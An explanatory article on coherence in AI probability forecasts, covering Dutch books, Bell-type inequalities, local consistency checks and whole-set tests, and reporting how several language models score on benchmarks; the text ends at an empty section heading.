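# Local consistency checks and global coherence in AI probability forecasts

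## What it takes for a set of probabilities to be coherent

A set of probabilities is coherent when at least one probability distribution reproduces all of them. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of no rain is incoherent, because the two probabilities must add up to 100% and these add up to 110%. Philosophers and statisticians have long discussed coherence as a standard for human belief. Researchers now apply it to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can give a probability for almost any question about the future. Many of their tests compare two, three or four related answers at a time. A set of answers can pass every such test even when no single distribution fits them all, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

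People usually grade forecasters by waiting to see what happens. AI systems already do well by that standard on questions that resolve fairly soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that nobody yet knows how their performance declines on other kinds. In a summer 2026 contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that this gap was far from statistically significant.

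A coherence test can be scored before any outcome is known, because it uses only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the questions. This is useful when someone needs to know today whether to trust a forecast about 2035. Testing a model on old questions with known outcomes is only a partial substitute for waiting, because the model may have seen those outcomes in its training data, as Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, and because some kinds of event have no suitable precedents. Using coherence tests, Paleka and colleagues could publish 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028 and score forecasters on them right away.

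### Events, atoms and joint distributions

An event is something a yes/no question asks about, such as a bill passing or a share price falling. An atom is one possible combination of answers to all the questions. If n questions have no logical connection, they have 2 to the power n atoms, so three questions have eight, from "yes, yes, yes" to "no, no, no". Logical connections reduce the number by ruling out some combinations. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) sorted the next day's return on a stock into four ranges. The return must fall in exactly one range, so there are only four atoms. The 14 events in their basic set are all the ways of picking one, two or three ranges.

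A joint distribution gives every atom a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of an event is the total weight of the atoms in which it occurs. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call stated probabilities q1, …, qn for events E1, …, En coherent if some distribution P satisfies qi = P(Ei) for every i. This definition applies to what a model states, and Andrews and Sarkar note that whether those statements express beliefs is a separate question.

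A local check covers only a small number of related forecasts, usually two to four. Paleka and colleagues use ten kinds. The simplest checks whether P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1. Another checks that P(AB), the probability that A and B both happen, is no higher than either P(A) or P(B) and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1. A whole-set test checks whether all the stated probabilities fit one joint distribution.

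### Dutch books

A second definition of coherence uses betting. Each stated probability becomes the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs, and a bettor may buy or sell the bet at that price. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that guarantees the bettor a profit.

Suppose a model prices an event at 0.6 and its complement, the event not occurring, also at 0.6. The bettor sells both bets for a total of 1.2. Exactly one of them must pay out, so the bettor pays 1 and keeps 0.2. If both prices were 0.4, the bettor would buy both bets for 0.8 and collect 1, again gaining 0.2. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. Selling both bets works there too, and the bettor keeps the full 1.2 in the unlikely case that neither party wins.

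The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti connected the two definitions in 1937. Stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. Andrews and Sarkar credit him with this equivalence, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Lehman and Kemeny, working independently in 1955, with the proof that coherent prices are safe from a Dutch book.

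If a joint distribution reproduces all the prices, then every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that made money in every atom would have a positive expected profit, so no such combination can exist.

The other half can be shown geometrically. Each atom can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each event that occurs in it. The coherent sets of probabilities are the weighted averages of these lists, and together they form a solid with flat faces. If a list of stated probabilities lies outside the solid, it is on the wrong side of at least one face. The equation of that face has one coefficient for each event, and with the right choice of sign, these coefficients are the stakes of a Dutch book.

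In one particularly incoherent set of real forecasts from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the next range up, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of the bet on each separate range and sells a third of a unit of the bet on the combined range gains about 0.011 whichever atom occurs.

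Nobody is actually trading against these models, and *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a long dispute over whether exposure to a sure loss makes a person irrational. A person can decline to bet, and the same prices would guarantee a gain to anyone on the other side. This dispute matters little for testing a forecaster, because the theorem is mathematical and the bets prove that no probability distribution fits the forecasts. The largest profit that a bettor can guarantee, called the arbitrage profit, also measures how incoherent the forecasts are.

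### Three questions that fit in pairs but not together

Suppose a parliament is considering three bills, A, B and C. A model gives each bill a 0.5 probability of passing, and each pair a 0.1 probability of both passing. None of these six forecasts looks odd.

For A, B and their conjunction, the conditions for coherence are the ones already given for a local check. In *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument and the Bell Inequalities*, Szabó (2007) writes down the distribution to show that these conditions are sufficient. Both bills pass with weight P(AB), only A passes with weight P(A) − P(AB), only B with weight P(B) − P(AB), and neither with the remaining weight. Here the weights are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. None is negative and they add up to 1, so the pair is coherent. The pairs BC and AC have the same numbers. The three distributions are also pairwise consistent, which means that they agree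 wherever they overlap. A has probability 0.5 in both of the pairs it belongs to, and the same is true of B and C.

Now consider the quantity

P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(AB) − P(BC) − P(AC).

In any single atom, each of the six events either happens or does not, so the quantity is the number of bills that pass minus the number of pairs that pass. The table lists all eight atoms, along with the outcome of some bets that the next paragraphs discuss.

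| Atoms | Bills minus pairs | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No bill passes | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1.2 |
| Only A; only B; only C | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.2 |
| Only A and B; only B and C; only A and C | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.2 |
| All three pass | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1.2 |

The quantity is at most 1 in every atom. Under any joint distribution, it is a weighted average of its values in the atoms, so it is still at most 1. The model's forecasts make it 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, so no joint distribution fits them.

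The bettor can also use the inequality to guarantee a profit. The bettor sells one bet on each bill at 0.5 apiece, collecting 1.5, and buys one bet on each pair at 0.1 apiece, paying 0.3. This leaves 1.2. After the votes, the bettor owes 1 for every bill that passes and receives 1 for every pair that passes. The net payment, shown in the middle column of the table, is never more than 1, so the bettor keeps at least 0.2. With six bets of one unit each, that is one thirtieth of the amount staked.

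*Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics* (Abramsky, 2020) derives a rule that makes the conflict easier to see. If m statements cannot all be true, their probabilities can add up to at most m − 1. Each of the three bills either passes or fails, so at least two must have the same outcome. The statements "A and B differ", "B and C differ" and "A and C differ" therefore cannot all be true, and their probabilities can total at most 2. But the model's forecasts imply a probability of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for each statement, for a total of 2.4. This limit is the same inequality with both sides doubled, and it belongs to a family that physicists call Bell-type inequalities. Abramsky calls data with this pattern "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent".

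Szabó, following the philosopher of physics Itamar Pitowsky, gives the full list of conditions for three events and their pairs. Besides the conditions on each pair, the list includes the bound of 1 above and three conditions of the form P(A) − P(AB) − P(AC) + P(BC) ≥ 0. The forecasts about the bills satisfy those three, since the left side equals 0.4 each time. They break only the bound of 1, which is the only condition that involves all six probabilities.

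### Boole's conditions of possible experience

The problem is much older than de Finetti's theorem. In *On the Theory of Probabilities* (1862), George Boole asked which numbers could be the probabilities of events with known logical connections. He called the resulting equations and inequalities the "conditions of possible experience". Only data that satisfy them can have come from actual observation.

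His method begins with atoms, which he called "ultimate possible alternatives". He gave each an unknown probability, wrote every known probability as a sum of the unknowns, and then eliminated the unknowns until only conditions on the known numbers remained. In his medical example, two-fifths of a large number of cases of a disease showed symptoms x and y together, two-thirds showed y and z, and four-fifths showed z and x. Out of every 15 patients, 10 had y and z and 12 had z and x, so at least 7 must have been in both groups and had all three symptoms. But only 6 of the 15 had x and y. The three figures therefore cannot all be true, although any two of them could be true together.

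Statisticians later used such conditions to catch errors. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, sets an exercise about a report on 1,000 cases in which attribute A appears 510 times, B 490 times and C 427 times. The pairs AB, AC and BC appear 189, 140 and 85 times. Here too, the counts for each pair of attributes are consistent on their own. But the sum of the single counts minus the sum of the pair counts is 1,013, which is 13 more than the number of cases, so the report must contain a mistake. The textbook suggests that the printer dropped a 1 and that the 85 should be 185, which would make all the counts consistent.

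### What failing and passing a check prove

If one joint distribution reproduces all of a model's forecasts, it also reproduces any handful of them. So if no distribution fits a handful, none fits the whole set. A single failed local check therefore proves incoherence, but passing local checks, even large ones, doesn't prove coherence. In the case of the bills, any five of the six forecasts are coherent, although all six together are not. For example, if P(AC) is removed, the other five fit a joint distribution in which P(AC) is 0.3, and if P(A) is removed instead, the other five fit one in which P(A) is 0.3.

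Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, states that the largest profit a bettor can guarantee never falls as the bettor is allowed to use more claims at a time, up to the whole set. For the bills, that profit is zero with up to five claims and one thirtieth of the stake with six. Adding claims can therefore reveal incoherence but can't remove it.

A failed check proves incoherence only if the questions have the logical relation that the tester assumes. Two questions about an election may look like opposites but differ in their deadlines or fine print. Paleka and colleagues had a second language model screen their questions for such mismatches. They also allowed for noise, counting a check as failed only when the violation was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. A forecaster can therefore pass a check in their results despite a small local error,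 as well as despite a large global one.

The most familiar check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, is also one of the weakest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) lists among the recent advances of AI forecasters that they "now understand probabilities add to 100%". The model in the example could meet this condition while giving every bill a 0.5 chance of failing and every pair a 0.9 chance of not passing together, and the bettor would still collect 0.2.

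### Accuracy and calibration

Coherence depends on how forecasts relate to one another, while accuracy depends on how close they are to the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but coherent. Accuracy is often measured by the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (coded 0 or 1), where lower is better. An incoherent forecaster can score better than a coherent one. If it rains, someone who gave rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain 0.2 scores 0.025, while someone who gave 0.5 to each scores 0.25.

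A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events it gives a probability of 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration, like accuracy, can only be measured once outcomes are known. A forecaster that always gives 90% to an event and 10% to its opposite is coherent on each pair, but it is badly calibrated if the events it gives 90% happen half the time.

Dragonevskiy found a version of this problem when training language models to give probabilities that a bettor could not exploit. In a 7-billion-parameter model, measured incoherence fell almost to zero while the model's confidence on most questions rose almost to its maximum. Part of the apparent coherence was, in Dragonevskiy's words, "confident degeneration rather than calibration". Certainty makes this kind of test easy to pass, since a model that gives 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation satisfies the complement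 check perfectly, whether or not the claim is true.

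## The view that small checks are enough to judge a forecaster

A forecaster that breaks a rule of probability has made at least one mistake, and a tester can know this without knowing what will happen. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this fact in an evaluation method meant for AI systems that outperform people. Human experts would be poor judges of such a system's individual decisions, but they could still notice when two of its answers contradicted each other.

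For example, nobody in 2023 could grade a forecast that Argentina had a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. But a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so if the same model gave Argentina less than a 50% chance of getting through, at least one of the two forecasts had to be wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

To build a check like this, a tester needs a relation between questions that guarantees a relation between their correct answers. For instance, if one event implies another, the correct probability of the first can't be higher than that of the second. The tester then looks for questions related in this way where the model's answers break the guaranteed relation. A single violation shows that at least one of the model's answers is wrong. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and have used it on ordinary programs since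 the 1990s.

The tests are easy to run because they need neither an outcome nor an expert who knows the right answer. Fluri and colleagues also mainly used rules that hold without exception, so they missed some errors, but nearly every violation they found was real.

### Chess, forecasts and legal decisions

The chess program Leela Chess Zero, already superhuman in 2023, rates each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Some changes to a position should not affect this rating. If the two players swap pieces and the board is mirrored, the player to move has the same prospects as before. If a player has only one legal move, making it does not change either player's prospects. Rotating the board also makes no difference if there are no pawns and castling is ruled out.

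The researchers tested 400,000 positions from a database of games and 200,000 random positions without pawns. Leela was usually consistent. Swapping the players' positions changed its rating by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. Rotating or reflecting the pawnless boards did so in 20.2%, and changed the rating by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A few failures were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black made it.

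When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of failures fell by a smaller factor, between 3 and 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the positions that produced the worst contradictions, found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A forecaster can therefore have a low failure rate on random checks and still make errors that a targeted search would find.

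For forecasting, they compiled 380 questions in 1,220 variants, taking most of the questions from the Autocast dataset. The models tested were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long superseded. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2. On the negation test, a violation was strong if the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

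| Rule | Questions compared | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 questions and their opposites | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 104 questions, each with three rewordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 quantities, such as sports records, forecast for five different years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 pairs of events, with the probability of each event alone and given the other | 68.6% | 58.8% |

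Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), because each product is the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4 did far better than its predecessor on the simpler rules but only slightly better on this one. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that more complicated checks could keep exposing errors after models had mastered the easy ones. When they asked the same question four times in identical words, random variation between answers accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases.

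They also tried to make the models more consistent through instructions. When they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. This evidently did not fix the other kinds of inconsistency, since strong paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and strong violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%, although the increase for Bayes' rule was only five of the 51 cases.

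The legal experiments dealt with decisions on which people disagree. In one, a language model predicted whether a European Court of Human Rights case involved a violation, based on a list of facts. In 500 cases, rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only when the model had been close to undecided. But rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight reversed half of its predictions that there was no violation.

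In the other experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants. The researchers made ten altered versions of each criminal record, some clearly better and some clearly worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. We can recognize this as a mistake without a theory of when bail is appropriate.

### How the forecasting test works

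Paleka and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the earlier work, turned the forecasting experiment into an automated test. They started with ordinary yes/no questions, taking 242 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and generating another 2,621 from news articles, all with outcomes between May and August 2024. Questions drawn from news tend to have the answer "yes", because articles report things that happened. To offset this, they had a language model change some of the details, so that a question about India's winter harvest led to similar ones about Pakistan, Turkey and Iran.

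GPT-4o then combined these base questions into groups with a known logical relation. For example, it could take questions about events A and B and write one about whether both will happen and another about whether at least one will. Random combinations often produce strange questions, such as how much SpaceX will be worth given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. So a language model rated 2,000 combinations by how relevant their questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check. The screening for mismatched deadlines and fine print came next.

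The forecaster answered every question in a separate query, without seeing the rest of the group. This makes the test harder, since a model that saw a question beside its opposite could subtract its first answer from 1 to get the second. A program then scored each group of answers. The researchers gave most models 500 groups for each of the ten checks, or about 15,000 forecasts per model. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview only 50 groups per check because it was expensive.

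In the table, P stands for the probability that the forecaster states, and AB means that A and B both happen.

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), where B is A in other words |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), where A implies B |
| And | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(AB) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) |
| Or | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) |
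| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(AB) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(AB) |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given AB) = P(ABC) |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

The last condition, whose name is short for "expected evidence", is the least familiar. Someone who is about to learn whether B is true will end up with one of two probabilities for A. Their average, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the person's current probability for A.

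### Inconsistency as a trader's profit

Fluri and colleagues used a different formula for each rule, which made the scores hard to compare or add up. Most of their formulas also treated equal gaps as equally bad. Forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 miss that total by 0.1, and so do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair includes a claim of near certainty. Paleka and colleagues replaced these formulas with the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

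If the forecaster offered unlimited bets at fixed prices, a trader could make unlimited profit from any inconsistency by raising the stakes. Limiting the total stake is one solution. Paleka and colleagues instead imagined a logarithmic market maker, an automated dealer that changes its price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from f to p gains log p − log f if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − f) if it doesn't. For example, moving a price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.18 if the event happens and loses 0.22 if it doesn't.

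Now suppose a model gives probability f to an event and g to its opposite. The trader moves the price of the event to p and the price of its opposite to 1 − p. If the event happens, the total profit is

2 log p − log[f(1 − g)].

If it doesn't happen, the profit is

2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − f)g].

Raising p increases the profit in one case and reduces it in the other, so the trader does best in the worst case by making the two equal. This happens when p/(1 − p) equals the square root of f(1 − g) divided by the square root of (1 − f)g. Putting that value of p back into either line gives the guaranteed profit:

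V(f, g) = −2 log(√[f(1 − g)] + √[(1 − f)g]).

When f and g add up to 1, the two square roots are f and 1 − f. They sum to 1, the logarithm of that sum is 0, and the trader has no guaranteed profit. With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, which sum to 0.1 more than 1, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and makes about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51, the excess is one tenth as large and the profit is about one hundredth as large, or 0.0001. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, but they yield about 0.057, more than five times the profit from 0.5 and 0.6.

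The same method works for the other checks. The trader chooses new prices for all the questions in a group, adds up the profits in each logically possible outcome, and looks for the prices that make the smallest total as large as possible. A bet on "B given A" is cancelled, with no gain or loss, if A doesn't happen. Paraphrase and Cond also have short formulas for the profit, but a computer has to find it numerically for most of the others.

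A group of forecasts fails when the trader's profit is at least 0.01, about what the trader makes from forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they had to pick a threshold. Using the same one for every check makes the test somewhat stricter for larger groups, because the trader can collect from more bets. They also report a version that adjusts for the number of questions. With that adjustment, one model's failure rate on ExpEvidence fell from 35% to 23%, while its rate on negation stayed at 49%.

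### Allowing for noise

Under the strict definition of coherence, even a small error counts as a violation. A model that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next has contradicted itself, but Paleka and colleagues argue that this is no reason to discard it as completely flawed. The trader's profit grows smoothly from zero, so a small inconsistency yields only a small profit. Their second measure, which they call frequentist, treats small errors as the ordinary result of sampling.

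The test starts with an ideal forecaster that runs a perfect simulation of the world n times and reports how often the event occurred. If the true probability is 50% and n is 400, its answers will typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points, and errors on separate questions will not cancel out exactly. The test is whether a real model's inconsistency is larger than this kind of error could reasonably produce.

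For negation, the score is

|P(A) + P(not A) − 1| / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) + P(not A)(1 − P(not A)) + 0.001].

The numerator is the gap, and the denominator reflects how much random variation to expect at those probabilities. The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a model is certain. A score above 0.129 counts as a failure. This threshold is 2.58, the number of standard deviations for a 99% confidence interval, times 0.05, or 1/√400. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 fail, so the boundary between passing and failing is almost the same for both measures.

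Paleka and colleagues chose 400 runs to set how strict the check is. They did not estimate how noisy any particular model was, so a failure shows that the inconsistency exceeds the allowance but not its cause.

### How often models failed in 2024

The next table gives the share of groups that failed by the profit measure. The o1-mini results come from the main experiment. o1-mini was a 2024 OpenAI model that reasoned before answering, and the researchers considered it among the best of its kind at the time. The last column shows results for GPT-4o, which they prompted to reason first, on the questions about the period up to 2028.

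| Check | o1-mini, questions from forecasting platforms | o1-mini, questions from news | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

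o1-mini failed more than half the time on negation, which involves nothing harder than adding two numbers. Both models did best on Consequence and And. These conditions are inequalities, so many different answers satisfy them, whereas an equation such as AndOr leaves room only for small errors. The frequentist measure gave similar results on most checks but was harsher on some. By that measure, o1-mini failed But on 79% of the groups from forecasting platforms and ExpEvidence on 69%.

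### The 2028 benchmark and later tests

The clearest example of this approach is the benchmark of 3,000 checks. It uses 900 questions written as if on 1 October 2024, with 300 groups of questions for each type of check. One question asks whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years before 2028, and another whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. An ordinary benchmark loses its value if a model sees the answers during training, but these questions did not yet have answers. A developer could still train a model specifically to pass the checks, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping part of any future version secret.

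Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025) used the benchmark to test whether training a model to forecast also makes it more consistent. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, plus 2,000 from Metaculus. The average guaranteed profit fell from 0.031 to 0.026, a 15% improvement, and the frequentist score improved by 4%. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19%, but these figures conflict with its detailed results.

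The average also hides large differences between checks. Training improved the model's forecasts and cut the trader's profit by 75% on And and by 67% on Consequence. But the model became worse at Negation, the simplest rule in the set, where the profit rose by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063. Even before training, Qwen3-8B's average was close to GPT-4o's 2024 average of 0.029.

Tests of other models on other questions had mixed results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models tested on a forecasting benchmark called Prophet Arena did very well on two simple checks. One covered mutually exclusive outcomes, such as different teams winning the same championship. The other covered outcomes where one implies another, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $220,000 and above $200,000. Both checks compared outcomes of a single forecasting event, whereas many of the groups in the 2024 test combined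 questions about different events.

However, models were still making simple errors in 2026. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches on questions published between May and July of that year. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the model's squared error averaged 0.047, which is about the error from a pair that adds up to 1.22. Its probabilities also failed to add up to 1 across sets of outcomes where exactly one had to occur, and it sometimes gave a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that included it. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025 and is no longer among the strongest models, so these results don't establish how the newest ones would do.

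### A proxy for forecasting skill

Paleka and colleagues propose using consistency as a proxy for accuracy when the true outcomes are not available. As evidence, they report that consistency correlated with Brier scores across the models they tested, strongly for some checks and weakly or not at all for others. They caution that they tested a limited selection of models and that future forecasters may not follow the same pattern.

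They also point out that a model can do well on a few checks without knowing anything. A model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence, and fails only But, Cond and CondCond. They therefore use many different checks, because they expect that a model without a consistent picture of the world will have difficulty satisfying all of them. This expectation is the strongest reason to think that small checks could be enough in practice, but it concerns how real models behave and is not a theorem.

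The view could also stop being true once developers start training models to pass the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. They suggest having an adversarial system search for new checks that the model is likely to fail, much as the genetic algorithm did for chess.

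Neither group presents passing the checks as proof of coherence. Fluri and colleagues write that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs" and that better models that pass simple checks still should not be trusted absolutely. Andrews and Sarkar, who prefer to test all the forecasts together, describe the ten checks as covering "selected cross-forecast consistency properties". The case for small checks does not depend on their covering more than that.

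## The view that only a test of the whole set measures coherence

Andrews and Sarkar test all of a model's forecasts together, using every logical relation among the events, because coherence is a property of the whole set. The forecasts pass if one joint distribution fits them all, and no further test of the same forecasts can then show them to be incoherent. If they fail, the test measures how far the set is from coherence.

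### The coherence polytope

A set of n forecasts is a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each event. The coherent points form a polytope, a flat-faced solid whose corners are the atoms.

An event and its opposite have two atoms, so their polytope is the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 lie off this segment. Two bills and their conjunction have four atoms. With the events in the order A, B, AB, the corners are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the polytope is a tetrahedron. Its four faces correspond to the conditions P(AB) ≥ 0, P(AB) ≤ P(A), P(AB) ≤ P(B) and P(A) + P(B) − P(AB) ≤ 1. The And check uses exactly these conditions, so it is already a whole-set test for these three events.

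The coherent forecasts for the three bills and their pairs form a six-dimensional polytope with eight corners and 16 faces, and each face corresponds to a condition that the forecasts must meet. Each pair contributes four of these conditions, and the other four involve all three bills. The forecasts in the example violate only one of the 16, which requires that the sum of the three single-bill probabilities minus the sum of the three pair probabilities be at most 1.

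Hess and Levine use the faces as a complete list of the inequalities that coherent forecasts must satisfy. A local check covers only a few events, so it can use only the inequalities that involve no other events.

### Incoherence as distance

Hess and Levine measure incoherence by how far the forecasts are from the nearest point in the polytope. They use a loss function L(p, q) that compares the stated probabilities q with a coherent set p, event by event, and adds up the penalties. The incoherence of q is the smallest loss that any coherent p can achieve. Under the conditions they give, exactly one p achieves this minimum, so the method also gives a unique correction.

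One of their penalties is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability differs from another:

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The other is the same formula with p and q swapped. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 on an event and its opposite, the nearest coherent forecasts are 0.5 and 0.5, and the divergences add up to about 0.041.

This is also the profit that Paleka and colleagues' formula gives for the same two forecasts. The two measures agree for any group of unconditional forecasts, because the largest profit a trader can guarantee in the logarithmic market equals the smallest total divergence from a coherent set. The same measure can therefore score two forecasts or a thousand. For the six forecasts about the bills, it gives about 0.019, nearly twice the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a group as failed. Their formula would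 detect the contradiction if applied to all six forecasts, but none of their ten checks puts these six questions in one group.

### The linear program

Andrews and Sarkar instead let a bettor trade at fixed prices and limit the total stake to one unit. They begin with an incidence matrix, M, which has a row for each event and a column for each atom. An entry is 1 if the event happens in that atom and 0 if it doesn't. This is the matrix for the bills:

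| Event | None | A only | B only | C only | A and B only | B and C only | A and C only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each column is a corner of the polytope. If the bettor stakes bᵢ on event i at price pᵢ, the bet gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in atom j. A negative stake means selling the bet. The bettor looks for the stakes that make the total gain in the worst atom as large as possible:

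maximize over b: the minimum over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, an optimization problem that standard software can solve exactly, although the number of atoms can become unmanageable. The answer is the arbitrage profit per unit staked.

This number is also the smallest limit on the change to any single forecast that still allows the whole set to be made coherent. To see why, suppose an opponent sees the bets and then chooses a joint distribution over the atoms. The opponent can do no better than put all the weight on the bettor's worst atom, so the bettor's guaranteed profit is unchanged.

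By the minimax theorem, the expected profit the bettor can guarantee is also unchanged if the opponent has to choose first. The bettor then knows the probability of every event under the opponent's distribution and stakes the whole unit on the event whose price is furthest from its probability. The expected profit equals that gap, so the opponent chooses the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible. This minimized gap is the correction.

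For the bills, spreading one unit evenly over the six bets guarantees a profit of 1/30 (about 0.033). The forecasts become coherent if the three single probabilities are lowered by 1/30, from 0.5 to 0.467, and the three pair probabilities are raised by 1/30, from 0.1 to 0.133. They then fit, for example, a distribution that gives probability 0.2 to each outcome in which exactly one bill passes and 2/15 to each outcome in which exactly two pass.

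No smaller correction would work. The sum of the singles minus the sum of the pairs must fall by 0.2, and only six numbers can change, so at least one must change by at least 1/30. The bettor can guarantee 1/30 but no more, because a correction of 1/30 is enough to make the forecasts coherent.

### What the stake limit leaves out

The profit depends on how the bettor's stakes are limited. De Bona and Staffel (2021) explain in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that when a limit of one unit applies to each bet instead of to the total, the guaranteed profit equals the smallest possible sum of corrections. For the bills, this sum is 6 × 1/30 = 0.2.

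The choice of betting limit matters most when a forecaster makes several unrelated mistakes. Suppose one model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite, and another makes the same mistake on each of two unrelated events. If the bettor can stake one unit in total, the guaranteed profit is 0.1 against either model. If the bettor can stake one unit on each bet, it is 0.2 against the first model and 0.4 against the second. Andrews and Sarkar's measure therefore uses all the forecasts to find the worst contradiction but does not add up separate ones.

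De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, showed that inconsistency measures based on distances coincide with those based on Dutch books. They also concluded that minimal inconsistent sets, the smallest groups of probabilities that contradict one another, are unsuitable for analysing probabilistic inconsistency. A simple count of such groups, for instance, would treat a gap of 0.001 the same as a gap of 0.5.

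*Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) agrees that a Dutch book proves that someone's probabilities are needlessly bad guides to action, but argues that the size of the betting loss is a poor measure of how bad they are.

Adding events can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so a profit of 0.01 on 100 events is a better result than the same profit on 14. Models can be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions.

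### The experiment on stock returns

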